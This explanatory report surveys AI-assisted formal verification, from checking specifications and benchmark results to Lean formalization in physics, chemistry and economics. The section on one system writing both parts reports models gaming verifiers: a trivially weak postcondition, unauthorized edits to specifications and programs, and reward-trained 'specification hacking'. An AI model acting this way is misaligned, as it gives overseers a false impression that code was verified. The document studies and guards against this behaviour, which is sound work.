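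### Testing a specification

People can test a specification much as they test a program, without trusting whoever wrote it. They check whether it accepts outputs they know are right and rejects outputs they know are wrong.

Post2Exe does this automatically, but it needs wrong outputs. Xie and colleagues got most of these by introducing bugs into the correct programs. They had a language model write five subtly broken versions of each, then used a standard tool to make small changes such as swapping one operator for another. They also altered some correct outputs directly. A typical puzzle had about 270 correct outputs and 2,600 wrong ones.

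In one puzzle, the program has to return the first and last position of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number isn't there. The postcondition accepted −9 and −8 as an answer because it defined what −1 and positions of zero or more mean, but didn't exclude other negative numbers. Post2Exe found 60 incomplete postconditions among the 854 it could convert. The other 152 came disproportionately from the harder puzzles, and it often couldn't convert them because they involved infinitely many values.

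Mutation testing means damaging a program and checking whether its specification rejects the result. For example, reversing a comparison in a correct `Max` would make it return 3 for the list 5, 3, 7. The weak definition of `MaxCorrect` accepts 3, so it is too loose.

*P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to more realistic software, using Lean specifications for central functions from 108 open-source libraries. Li and colleagues confirmed that the specifications accepted the original libraries' outputs on the libraries' own tests. When they changed the libraries' behaviour in various ways, the specifications rejected 98.6% of the changes. An AI reviewer also scored each specification for whether it was trivial or irrelevant, and the average was 82.7%. These figures describe the final versions, since Li and colleagues revised every specification until its combined score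 reached 80%.

Both methods need a correct program to start from. A company replacing an old library has one, but developers building something new don't, so they have to supply the right outputs themselves. Testing is therefore easiest for the kind of software that, according to the intermediate view, people are already likely to verify.

Testing a specification by proving a consequence that should follow from it doesn't require a correct program. For example, a list has only one largest number, so two answers that both satisfy `MaxCorrect` should be equal. This is easy to prove under the original definition. If a and b both satisfy it, then a is in the list and nothing in the list is larger than b, so a ≤ b. By the same argument b ≤ a, so they are equal. The proof fails under the weak definition, which allows both 0 and 7. The test doesn't catch every mistake, since a definition of the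 smallest number would also pass it.

Li and colleagues used similar properties to connect several functions. One of the libraries they used, Fabric, runs commands on remote computers and stores its settings at several levels of priority. If a program sets the same option at low priority and then at high priority, reading the option should return the high-priority value. A developer can tell whether that statement is right without knowing how either function works.

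Specifications that no program can satisfy need another test. CLEVER counted two specifications as equivalent if no program could satisfy either, and two of Claude's proofs passed this way. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring an example program for each specification, with a proof that the program satisfies it.

De Moura hoped that trying to prove a program correct would expose a bad specification. On CLEVER, such attempts revealed only about half of the faults in the reference specifications. In 34 cases Claude wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty specification, usually because the fault had made the specification easier to satisfy. Earlier researchers had tested the CLEVER specifications on many generated inputs and flagged 18 exercises. Comparing each reference specification with a second one written from the same English description exposed far more.

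### How long it takes people to check

All these tests can miss a requirement that nobody thought of, so people still have to read the specification. The optimists' argument depends on this being much less work than reading the code.

Xie and colleagues report that expert review took about seven minutes per puzzle. The reviewers knew Verus well, and that time included looking over the proof and confirming that the website had accepted the code. The paper gives no separate time for reading the code, so we can't tell whether that is quicker than the review. The figure does suggest that a specialist can review one small function in minutes.

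The lengths of specifications and programs give some indirect evidence. In VeriContest the median specification is 26 lines and the median program 33, so someone who checks only the specification reads about a fifth fewer lines, and also avoids reading the proof, which has a median of 94 lines. In Verina the medians are 4 lines for the specification and 9 for the code. The saving can be much larger for a big program with a simple purpose, such as Cedar, whose Lean model is about a tenth as long as its Rust code. For messy applications, *The Specification Spectrum* predicts that the specification will be longer than the code. The puzzles in VeriContest and Verina fall between these two cases, and the optimists' claim that a specification is much shorter than its program is only weakly true for them.

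Expert readers also miss errors in specifications. In VeriContest, the main expert review found 45 specifications that needed correction, and Post2Exe later found 60 more. Across all checks, Xie and colleagues corrected 132 specifications, or 13% of the collection. Two experts independently reviewed the 152 postconditions that Post2Exe couldn't convert, and they disagreed about 21.

One of the corrected specifications was for a puzzle about using up slices of tomato and cheese. The program should return two numbers if there is a way to use everything, and an empty list if there isn't. In simplified form, the change was:

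```
original:   two numbers returned  ==>   a solution exists
corrected:  two numbers returned  <==>  a solution exists
```

The original specification requires only that the program not return two numbers when there is no solution, so a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. The two versions differ by one character, and the two reviewers at first disagreed about whether anything was wrong.

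### When one system writes both parts

Writing and checking specifications becomes harder if a company trains one model to write the program, the specification and the proof, and rewards it whenever the verifier accepts the proof. This training would favour weak specifications, just as it would favour weak theorems in a prover that chooses its own. On the VeriContest puzzles, GPT-5.5 proved a correct program against the experts' specification in only 14% of first attempts. It would succeed far more often if it could choose a specification that required almost nothing.

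One VeriContest puzzle shows what such a reward would favour. It is the puzzle about the first and last position of a number, and this time the models had to write everything themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct search program and proved it against this postcondition:

```
result.len() == 2
```

Verus accepted Claude's proof, and the program passed every test. But the postcondition requires only that the answer consist of two numbers, so a program that always returned 0 and 0 would also satisfy it. GPT-5.5 wrote a much stronger specification for the same puzzle, but Verus rejected its attempt because part of the proof was wrong. A reward for acceptance would therefore go to Claude's answer, despite its weaker specification. The test offered no such reward, so the example shows that models sometimes write very weak specifications, but not why.

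Vempaty and colleagues found similar cases in their own system before they added the automatic check. About 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted did not refer to the specification. One contained incorrect code that Dafny had verified only to return a non-negative result. They caution that confirming the 27% would require the original audit records.

Models also change parts of a task they are supposed to leave alone. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a finished specification and program and asked only for the proof, it altered the specification or the program in about 31% of its attempts, which accounted for 36% of its failures. The evaluation discarded these answers automatically. Some of the changes may have been innocent, and the figures don't separate changes to the specification from changes to the code. But a company that didn't compare the files could easily have accepted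 a proof about a different specification or program.

More direct evidence comes from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), which describes a model trained with rewards for Dafny programs that passed verification. The specifications came with the tasks, and some were weak. The model's answers quickly became short and repetitive. It returned a constant when the postcondition required too little, and just called a helper function when the task file already contained one that solved the problem. The paper calls this "specification hacking" and notes that the verifier's verdicts were correct for the specifications as written. Having someone other than the model write the specification therefore doesn't prevent this behavior if the specification is weak.

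Other researchers now plan for this behaviour. *SpecRL* (2026) trains a model to write specifications, and gives no reward for the postcondition `true`, which every output satisfies, or the precondition `false`, which allows no inputs. Without this rule, a meaningless specification that verifies could score higher than a serious attempt that fails. The rule is a precaution, and doesn't show how often a model would have written such specifications. *ExVerus* (2026) reports that many tasks in a dataset of verification exercises had conditions that were always true. It used a language model to judge each task five times and kept the 67 that passed a majority vote.

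A ban on `true` and `false` is easy to get around. It would allow both the postcondition that Claude wrote for the search puzzle and the weak version of `MaxCorrect`. Rewarding the model for specifications that reject wrong outputs is better, because the model then gains nothing by weakening a specification, at least for the outputs in the test. *SpecRL* bases part of its reward on tests of this kind.

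It is safest to have someone other than the program's author write the specification, and to require a proof against it. Ye and colleagues do this in their full test, where the model writes its own specification but has to prove its program correct against a reference specification. A benchmark already includes that reference, but a company with a new product has to pay for one, or at least for examples and for someone to read the specification the AI wrote. Asking a second AI model to write the specification removes the incentive to weaken it, but both models could still misread the requirements in the same way.

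## Whether AI can prove real software correct

A developer who has a good specification, perhaps copied from a published standard, still has to prove that a program meets it. During 2026 AI became very good at this for short functions. Whole systems are much harder, and there is far less evidence about how well AI does on them.

### seL4 and CompCert

A few teams verified large programs before AI could help. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Its developers proved in Isabelle that the C code meets a formal specification, which rules out crashes and undefined behaviour. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers later proved that the kernel also protects the confidentiality and integrity of data. By Kleppmann's figures,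 the 8,700 lines of C took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about 23 lines of proof and half a day of work per line of code.

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof in Rocq that the compiled program behaves as the source program does. Xavier Leroy, who led the project, reported in 2009 that it had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. About 76% of those lines were proof and 14% were the compiler itself, an average of five to six lines of proof per line of compiler.

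Both theorems rest on assumptions. The original seL4 proof assumed that the C compiler, the hardware and some assembly code were correct. CompCert's proof didn't cover all of the front end, which reads the source text. kirancodes recounts that researchers who tested CompCert in 2011 with randomly generated C programs found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimizations. Paulson similarly remarks that people don't seem to find bugs in seL4's verified code. The quality of the verified code was excellent, but very few companies could afford half a day of work per line.

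### Scores up to early 2026

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collects 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Vericoding is the paper's term for having a model write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. Solutions typically need fewer than 100 lines. On most tasks, each model had five attempts and saw the verifier's error messages after each one.

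In the paper's headline results, at least one of nine models solved 82.2% of the tasks in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. The best single model did considerably worse in each language. Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a sample of the successful answers by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language.

The three languages had partly different tasks, so the figures don't show which language is easiest for AI. AlgoVeri, published by Zhao and colleagues in February 2026, addresses this with equivalent specifications for 77 textbook algorithms in all three. Its algorithms are also harder. A red-black tree, for example, stores sorted data so that every path from the top passes through the same number of black nodes. Proving that one local rearrangement keeps the data in order is fairly easy, but to verify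 a whole insertion, the model has to prove that the rule about black nodes still holds throughout the tree.

| Test and model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding, any of nine models | 82.2% | 44.2% | 26.8% |
| Vericoding, best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| AlgoVeri, Gemini 3 Flash (15 rounds) | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| AlgoVeri, GPT-5.3 Codex (8 rounds) | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

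The AlgoVeri scores exclude programs that an AI judge rejected for cheating or for using a simpler algorithm than the task asked for. In Dafny, the verifier accepted 55.8% of Gemini's answers, and the judge then rejected more than a quarter of those. When a specification describes only the result, a model can choose a slow method that is easy to prove correct.

### Why Lean scored lowest

Dafny's solver fills in most of the small steps of a proof, while in Lean the model has to write them out or find a tactic that does. Zhao and colleagues found that models sometimes made up tactics and lemmas. Their specifications may also have put Lean at a disadvantage, because they had the same form in all three languages even where a Lean user would have chosen a different one.

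Bursuc and colleagues suggest that the models' Lean training data was mostly mathematics and included few proofs about programs. They add that a person writing Lean constantly sees what remains to be proved, but their models received this information only five times per task.

Better training and more feedback could remove most of these difficulties, and results from later in 2026 suggest that they did. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AWS system that gives Anthropic's Fable 5 constant access to Lean and lets it hand parts of a proof to copies of itself. By October the system had proved or refuted all 77 statements in AlgoVeri and all 189 in Verina.

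It also settled 597 of 600 conditions in NTP4VC, a collection from industrial verification work. Earlier specialized provers had settled at most 3% in eight attempts. Much of the planning was already done, because these are single conditions taken from larger verification efforts.

In 2025, Harmonic's Aristotle settled 183 statements from the Verina benchmark, but it refuted 23 of them, which shows that those statements were false. The AlgoVeri result is also hard to compare with the February scores, because Ganguly and colleagues gave their system fixed statements to prove, while the February models had to write the programs too. Even with these caveats, a score of 7.8% or 11.7% is a very poor measure of what AI can do in Lean now.

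### A thousand short programs

VeriContest, a collection of 1,007 Rust programs, shows the same change. In May 2026, when given a Rust program, GPT-5.5 could prove it correct on the first attempt only 14% of the time. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,007 correct. Its authors work for Asymptotic, a company that sells verification, and the paper describes the company's own tool. The tool uses a modified version of Aeneas to translate the Rust code into Lean and turns the specifications into 1,325 theorems, which AI agents then prove.

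One of the programs reverses the digits of a number. Leaving out negative numbers, it works like this:

```
cur = x, res = 0
while cur is not 0:
    res = res * 10 + (last digit of cur)
    cur = cur without its last digit
return res
```

If x is 123, the pair (cur, res) goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and finally (0, 321). The program must return 0 if the reversed number doesn't fit in 32 bits. For example, 1,999,999,999 fits, but its reversal, 9,999,999,991, doesn't.

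The specification defines reversal as a mathematical function on numbers of any size, with the same rule about results that don't fit. To connect this function to the loop, the prover needs an invariant. Claude's invariant was essentially that applying the function to the current pair gives the same answer at every step of the loop. At the start that answer is the reversal of x, and at the end, when cur is 0, it is res. Claude found the invariant and wrote about 150 lines of Lean in two minutes.

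The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole collection cost $1,792. A second run, which used Claude only where a cheaper model failed, proved everything again for a recorded $643. On a sample of ten theorems, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra also proved all ten, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none with the same tool. Much of the improvement therefore comes from better models.

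The median program in VeriContest has 33 lines, so the collection contains very roughly 33,000 lines and the proofs cost about five cents a line. That is far cheaper than seL4, which took half a day a line, but the VeriContest programs are much easier to verify. Each one stands alone, whereas functions in a kernel share memory and depend on one another's guarantees. The agents also had the unusual advantage that every program already had a Verus proof, so they weren't trying to prove anything false. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how much will carry over to customers' code, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

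Ganguly and colleagues got a much weaker result on similar programs. They had AI solve LeetCode puzzles in Rust, translated the solutions with Aeneas and had AI write statements about them. Given 30 minutes per statement, their system proved 1,054 of 2,000 (52.7%). It did best on statements about edge cases, at 84.1%, and worst on explicit contracts, at 31.0%.

The time limit alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 53% and 100%, since nine in ten of the VeriContest proofs took less than nine minutes. Ganguly and colleagues used a different model, and some of their 943 unresolved statements may be false. They removed statements for which a quick search found a counterexample, but such a search misses some false statements. Their translated programs may also be harder to reason about. Running each prover on the other's theorems would help separate these explanations.

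### Programs with several functions

In August 2026, Li and colleagues published Lean4Commit0, a collection of Lean specifications they wrote for 108 open-source libraries. It comes closer to the software that companies use. Each library is one task, with about five functions to write and five theorems to prove, and some theorems connect several functions. An agent had three hours and $30 per library.

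With Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary Lean agent completed 15 of the 108 libraries (13.9%), and the best method completed 24 (22.2%). These results predate Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which would probably do better. The libraries were much harder for Opus 4.7 than Verina's single-function exercises, of which it solved up to 74.6% in the same experiments.

The method that did best, P³, has the model plan the program and the proof together. Suppose a function has to return the largest number in a list. It can go through the list and keep the largest number seen so far. This program is short, but its proof needs a more general claim that holds for any starting value. The function can instead compare the first number with the largest of the rest, and the proof then follows the same steps as the program. A model that writes the program first may choose the version with the harder proof and work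 on that proof for a long time before this becomes clear.

This makes proofs easier, but it can also affect the program. When the task was to delete an entry from a type of red-black tree, an agent that wrote the program before the proof produced 6,344 lines without finishing the proof. P³ wrote a program that rebuilds the tree, and finished in 1,105 lines. Rebuilding a whole tree is usually slower than repairing it in place, so a company that cares about speed may have to do the harder proof.

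### Existing code

The VeriContest programs were written to solve puzzles, and in Lean4Commit0 the AI has to write the code itself. But most companies would like proofs about code they already have.

*Leanstral 1.5* (2026), from the French AI company Mistral AI, describes a test of the open model Leanstral on Rust code from 57 repositories. A tool called Aeneas translated the code into Lean, and the model guessed which properties the code was meant to have. The model then tried four times to prove each property and, if it failed, four times to disprove it. It found 47 properties that the code violated. Eleven of these pointed to real bugs, and nobody had reported five of those bugs on GitHub.

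One bug was in a function that decodes signed numbers. In the format it reads, an odd number n stands for −(n + 1)/2, so 1 means −1 and 3 means −2. When n is the largest 64-bit number, n + 1 does not fit in 64 bits, so the program either crashes or silently returns a wrong answer, depending on how the developer compiled it. Ordinary tests could easily miss this.

The bugs are real, but 36 of the 47 alarms were false. Someone had to separate the real bugs from the false alarms, and Mistral AI doesn't report how long that took. Finding a bug is also a smaller achievement than proving that none remain.

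The 1,200 theorems from Syme's Lean Squad took almost no human labour, but the count is hard to interpret because a trivial fact about one function counts as much as a proof that a whole component works. AI also wrote the specifications, so a theorem may only describe what the code already does. The bugs found in the drone autopilot are better evidence that some of the work mattered.

Sergey's verification of the Move borrow checker needed much more human help, but the result was more ambitious. The project produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days, or about 1,400 lines a day. The seL4 team averaged roughly 45 lines of proof per person per day. This comparison overstates the progress if Claude's proofs are wordier, and the two projects proved different kinds of theorem. Reasoning about calls between functions, which needed new ideas from Sergey, took two days.

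### Generating the conditions

Proof assistants also have trouble turning large programs and their specifications into logical conditions, and a more capable model doesn't solve this. Dafny does the conversion with ordinary software, but a tool inside a proof assistant usually has to give the kernel a proof of every step. In June 2026 Lean's developers said that this approach "has not scaled so far" and that researchers had documented the same problem in Rocq.

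Andres Erbsen of Google reduced the problem to a tiny example:

```
input b
a := b
a := a + a
a := a - b
```

The last two lines repeat n times. The task is to prove that a ends up equal to the input and that the rest of memory hasn't changed. A person sees at once that each repetition turns b into 2b and back into b.

Lean has to go through the program line by line and record the value of each variable. With its ordinary tactics, the time this takes grows faster than the length of the program. For example, if every step re-examines everything that came before, a program with ten times as many lines takes about a hundred times as long to process. Copying can make this much worse. After 20 repetitions, the value of a contains about two million copies of b if it is written out in full without simplification.

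The developers' remedy is SymM, a new framework that stores repeated expressions once and reuses work from earlier steps. On Erbsen's example, the time grew in proportion to the program's length for up to 1,000 repetitions. The developers also moved Velvet, a verifier in Lean that works much like Dafny, to SymM. Before the change, Velvet was about three times slower than Dafny. Afterwards it was faster on 24 of 27 tests and competitive on the other three.

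These preliminary results come from SymM's developers, and 27 tests don't show how it would perform on software the size of an operating system. But the results suggest that Lean can match Dafny's speed without giving up its small kernel. The developers wrote that without such improvements, verifying something as large as Signal would be "too slow and painful".

Using AI adds to the computing needed. For their hardest proofs, Ganguly and colleagues used more than 300 copies of the model in a single run. One machine's Lean installation could not serve that many, so they spread the checking across computers with Mathlib already loaded. Loading Mathlib takes tens of seconds, but each check after that takes about 0.2 seconds.

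### Programs that do several things at once

Most of the programs in these tests run alone, from start to finish. A web server or an operating system handles many tasks at once, and the result can depend on their order. Suppose two parts of a program, called threads, each add 1 to a counter that stands at 5. If both read the 5 before either writes its answer, both write 6 and one addition is lost. Two threads with ten steps each can run in 184,756 different orders, and a proof has to cover all of them.

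Serbanuta and colleagues explain that Aeneas can turn Rust functions into mathematical ones because Rust's rules guarantee that while a function may change a value, nothing else can access it. The method doesn't directly apply to a counter that several threads share, because another thread may change the counter between two steps.

Researchers have methods for writing proofs about multithreaded programs, but the success rates above don't measure how well AI can use them. Ganguly and colleagues left out programs with persistent state and most kinds of shared data. The original seL4 proof also avoided much of the difficulty because it covered a kernel running on one processor core.

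### Code outside the proof

Real programs depend on libraries, compilers and operating systems that usually have no proofs. Both known bugs in the verified Lean version of zlib, for example, were outside the part the proofs covered.

This problem already appears in VeriContest, where two of the puzzle solutions used Rust's standard hash tables, which look up stored values quickly. Translating them would have brought unproved assumptions into Lean, so Serbanuta and colleagues replaced the tables with simple lists. They argue that the results are the same, but a developer who needs the speed of a hash table can't make that replacement, so someone has to verify the library's table or trust it.

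The translation from Rust to Lean also needs testing. Serbanuta and colleagues ran the Lean versions of 105 programs on 19,555 test cases and found no differences from the originals. This is good evidence for short programs, though it isn't a proof that the translator is correct.

Aeneas handles safe Rust, the part of the language that follows its strict memory rules. Programmers sometimes need "unsafe" code, whose safety they have to ensure themselves. According to Lean, unsafe code accounts for about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in the Rust ecosystem. A Google team is building a tool called Anneal that lets developers write Lean specifications next to unsafe code. If an operation's internals can't be inspected, developers can declare its behaviour as an axiom, but the proof then depends on that axiom being correct.

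### Keeping proofs up to date

A finished proof applies to only one version of a program. Proofs that depend on a solver can be fragile, as de Moura found with Z3 at Microsoft. Z3 helped to find thousands of defects, but in whole-program verification, small edits to the code could make proofs fail. Someone looking for bugs can ignore a question the solver fails to answer, but a proof is incomplete until every question is answered.

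An unchanged Lean proof will continue to pass the same kernel, but it can fail when the program, Mathlib or Lean changes. Ganguly and colleagues could port only 143 of CLEVER's 161 exercises to the version of Lean they used, although CLEVER was little more than a year old.

If a proof costs a dollar, a developer can throw it away and have AI write another. This would work well for the VeriContest programs, where redoing everything costs less than $2,000. But in a large system, one change can affect many proofs. Suppose 300 functions use the same table and a developer adds a rule that the table can't contain duplicates. Every function that writes to the table now needs a new proof, even if its code hasn't changed. If one of them breaks the rule, someone has to decide whether to change the function or the rule.

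The SymCrypt team's proofs have survived many rewrites, but the specification stays the same. Mistral AI built FLTEval from real changes to Buzzard's project on Fermat's Last Theorem, so it comes somewhat closer to testing ordinary maintenance, though in mathematics rather than software. In July 2026, Leanstral completed 43.2% of these tasks with up to eight attempts at each. It had solved 87% of the problems in PutnamBench, which come from a university mathematics competition. The model was much better at self-contained problems than at working within a large body of existing proofs, although newer models may have narrowed the gap.

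### A test on a whole system

For short, sequential functions with a ready specification, the effort of proof is probably no longer a serious barrier. To show the same for real software, someone would have to verify a system that nobody has verified before, with shared data, several threads and at least 10,000 lines of code, about the size of seL4. People outside the project should write and review the specification before the AI starts, so that it can't choose an easier one.

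The team would then report everything it spent on the proof, including failed attempts and the hours of any experts who helped. If the proof cost less than writing the program, instead of about ten times as much, most companies with a good specification could afford a proof. The team should also keep the system in use for a year and record the cost of repairing the proofs after each change.

A cheaper first step would be to run current models on Lean4Commit0. If they completed nearly all 108 libraries, the difficulty of connecting several functions would look temporary. If the cost per line instead rose steeply as programs grew, we could learn little about verifying operating systems from cheap proofs of short functions.

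## What a machine-checked proof can establish in science

The gap between a model and the thing it describes is usually much wider for scientific theories than for software, because people design programs but not natural systems such as lakes and molecules.

A scientific claim has three parts that can be wrong: its assumptions, the derivation from those assumptions, and the data. Suppose an epidemiologist assumes that cases of a disease double every week, derives that 1,000 cases will become 8,000 in three weeks, and compares this with hospital records. A proof assistant can check that doubling 1,000 three times gives 8,000. It also requires the epidemiologist to state the doubling as a premise, which others can question. But it can't establish whether cases do double every week or whether the hospitals counted them properly.

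### Gas molecules on a surface

Chemists use the Langmuir model to predict how much of a surface a gas will cover at a given pressure. Molecules land on free sites and leave occupied ones, and at equilibrium the two rates are equal. Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover*, derived the model in Lean from these premises:

```
landing rate:    r_ad = k_ad · P · S
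leaving rate:    r_d  = k_d · A
equilibrium:     r_ad = r_d
site balance:    S₀ = S + A
definitions:     K = k_ad / k_d    and    θ = A / S₀

conclusion:      θ = K·P / (1 + K·P)
```

P is the pressure, S is the number of free sites, A is the number of occupied ones, and θ is the fraction of sites occupied. Setting the two rates equal gives A = K·P·S. The total S₀ is then S·(1 + K·P), and dividing A by S₀ gives the conclusion, θ = K·P/(1 + K·P). If K is 1, the gas covers half the surface at a pressure of 1 and 91% at a pressure of 10.

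The proof also needed three conditions that the usual derivation leaves out, each ruling out a zero denominator. One is that k_d isn't zero. If it were, molecules would never leave the surface and it would fill up, so θ would be 1. But Mathlib defines division by zero as zero, so K would be 0 and the formula would give θ = 0.

A chemist would probably accept these conditions without question. The physical assumptions matter more, such as the assumption that all sites are alike. Lean didn't require anyone to state this one in words. It is implicit in using a single k_ad and a single k_d for the whole surface, and Bobbin and colleagues point out that in the proof the rate equations are just combinations of real numbers. Formalization therefore exposes every assumption that the algebra needs, but someone who knows chemistry still has to explain why the equations should hold.

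Suppose that half the sites hold molecules tightly, with K = 10, and the other half loosely, with K = 0.1. At a pressure of 1 the gas covers half the surface, as the model with K = 1 predicts. At a pressure of 10 it covers about 75%, but the model predicts 91%. The Lean proof is still valid, but the model is wrong for this surface, and only a measurement would show that.

The version of the article that Bobbin and colleagues first submitted had an equation with S where S₀ belonged. Neither they nor the referees noticed the mistake, but a reader of the preprint did. Lean would have rejected the same mistake in a formal proof, but it doesn't check the equations printed in an article.

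### Two Higgs fields

Physicists have found at least one more serious error by formalizing a paper. The Standard Model of particle physics has one Higgs field, and a popular extension has two. The potential V of the extended model gives an energy for every combination of field values. Physicists call V stable if it never falls below some fixed limit.

A widely cited paper of 2006, by Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel, gave a test for stability. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, describes formalizing it as a tick-box exercise that turned up an error. In simplified notation, the potential is:

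```
V = K · J₂(k) + K² · J₄(k)
```

Here K is the overall strength of the two fields, and k describes how they relate to each other and can be thought of as a direction. In every direction, the test requires either that J₄ is positive or that J₄ is zero and J₂ isn't negative. If J₄ is positive, the K² term dominates when K is large, so V can't keep falling. Any potential that passes the test therefore has a lowest value in each direction.

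The 2006 paper concluded that such a potential is stable, but the lowest values in different directions might have no lower bound. In Tooby-Smith's example, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)², where k₁ and k₂ are components of k. V is always zero in the direction k₁ = 1. If k turns 0.1 radians from that direction towards negative k₂, the lowest value of V is about −100. At 0.01 radians it is about −10,000, and it keeps falling without limit as the angle shrinks towards zero. Tooby-Smith proved in Lean that this potential passes the test but is unstable.

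In English, "V has a limit in every direction" is easy to confuse with "V has one limit for all directions". An author writing in a formal language has to choose between them. Tooby-Smith also proved a corrected test, which requires one limit that works for every direction.

The main stability theorem of the 2006 paper is false as stated, but little seems to have depended on the faulty part. The error affects only potentials on the border between stable and unstable. Many physicists look only at the J₄ term when they discuss stability, and their conclusions still hold.

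Tooby-Smith wrote the formalization without much help from AI, and believes it is the first to expose a non-trivial error in a physics paper. He chose the paper because he thought it was probably correct. He suggests that many other papers may contain such errors, but few physics research papers had been formalized before, so one error is too little evidence for an estimate. He also has a stake in the answer, as the founder of a physics library in Lean.

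### Gaps and hidden assumptions

The generalized quantum Stein's lemma, a result in quantum information theory, is a less clear case. Its original proof had a gap, but people found the gap before anyone formalized the result. Checking the corrected proof in Lean exposed some further minor imprecisions, according to *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026).

In economics, Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem implies that rational people who start from the same beliefs can't "agree to disagree". *Economists have been teaching an unproven proof for 50 years* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that when Axiom formalized the theorem, it found a gap, an assumption that Aumann had stated but never proved. When Scott Kominers, a Harvard economist who works with Axiom on the project, asked his colleagues about the assumption, they told him that it made sense and that Aumann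 knew it.

That sounds like a missing step in a correct proof, which is much less serious than the headline suggests. Lichtenberg doesn't identify the assumption or name any later result that turned out to be wrong. Kominers hopes such work will make antitrust cases more precise, because the statistics used in them come from economic models. Brian Albrecht, an economist who uses Lean but has no connection with Axiom, told Lichtenberg that the big disputes in antitrust "aren't about proving results in a model". They are more often about what the market is and who competes in it.

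Having AI check papers written in ordinary language for errors would take less work than machine-checking proofs, but so far it has worked badly. Toda (2026) gave several AI models four published papers in economic theory, each with a known error. ChatGPT Pro did best and sometimes constructed a counterexample, but no model located a true error without substantial help from a person. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) cites a test called SPOT, in which AI tools missed many significant errors in published manuscripts and raised many false alarms.

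### Libraries for physics, chemistry, statistics and economics

Formalizing a paper is much easier if somebody has already defined its basic concepts. Mathlib provides such definitions for mathematics, and 772 people had contributed to it by September 2026. The libraries for other sciences are younger, and several are less than a year old.

The main library for physics is Physlib. It began as *HepLean* (2024), a project for high-energy physics, which grew into PhysLean and then merged with a library for quantum information. It covers basic subjects such as electromagnetism as well as parts of string theory and quantum field theory. Its contributors start from whatever equations a physicist would, rather than trying to derive all of physics from one set of axioms. The theorems therefore hold only if those equations do.

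Reviewers check the definitions in Physlib, according to Krippendorf and colleagues. They read every contribution to the core library, and a separate section, PhyslibAlpha, accepts work after a lighter review. Mathlib can pay some of its reviewers, but Physlib has no such arrangement yet. Many physics projects accept a new definition only with proofs that it has the expected symmetries, limits and special cases. Reviewers must also watch for theorems that are true by definition. For example, someone could define a closed system as one whose energy never changes, then prove that closed systems conserve energy.

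Krippendorf and colleagues find AI much weaker at choosing definitions than at writing proofs. They know the subject well but aren't neutral, since Tooby-Smith helps run Physlib and Sarra works for a company that sells AI tools for formalization.

Formalization in chemistry consists mostly of individual projects rather than a shared library. Besides the Langmuir model, Bobbin and colleagues formalized the BET theory of adsorption, some gas laws and the equations of motion. Tyler Josephson, one of those colleagues, has since helped formalize chemical reactors at constant temperature and the calculation of surface areas, according to the references in *Towards a Formalised Framework for Analog Electronics and Circuit Theory* (2026).

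StatLib, a library for mathematical statistics, started in June 2026, according to Lean FRO. It had reached version 0.1.0 by late November, according to Reservoir's *Statlib* page. A separate library, *StatsMLlib*, has 90 modules on statistics and learning theory and no unproved steps. Such a library might include a theorem that the average of many independent measurements approaches the true mean. A scientist who cites the theorem must still check that the measurements were independent.

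In June 2026, Axiom announced EconLib, a public library that outside economists could extend, though it wasn't yet online. Kominers leads it with Axiom's staff. Garg (2026) describes *ECONCSLIB*, a separate library for research where economics and computer science meet. A language model writes the Lean code, and people, with some help from a model, compare each formal statement with the claim in the original paper.

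*formal-mathfin*, a library of mathematical finance, records 804 results, of which 766 have full proofs and 19 prove less than their names suggest. Each entry states what it leaves out. Coelho (2026), who wrote the library, concludes that it certifies and unifies known results but has not led to new financial theory.

### Google DeepMind's essay

*Conjecture Machines*, an essay Google DeepMind published in July 2026, discusses how to validate the ideas that AI produces for scientists. It recommends Lean for mathematics and computer science, where a computer can do the whole check. For the other sciences, it asks governments to pay for laboratories. The Lean FRO's project history makes the essay sound more ambitious than it is by describing it as being about Lean as "the validation layer for AI-generated science".

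Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two from the literature, and Co-Scientist, an AI system from DeepMind, chose three. In tests on human liver cells, Peltz's two had no benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the fibrosis. Lean could have checked a dose calculation or the mathematics behind the statistical analysis, but nobody could have proved which drugs would work, because that depends on facts about liver cells that no one knew beforehand.

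DeepMind expects AI to make hypotheses easy to produce, while tests remain slow and expensive. Automated laboratories should help in some fields, but cells still need time to grow. The company is investing in such laboratories and offers Co-Scientist to researchers, so it would benefit if governments took its advice. Still, it makes more modest claims about what a proof can do than some others make for Lean.

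### A proposal for all the sciences

Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), three chemists in Moscow, make a broader proposal in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*. An AI agent would propose the assumptions, and a scientist would approve or reject them. The agent would then derive its answer in Lean, and the scientist would read only the assumptions and conclusions.

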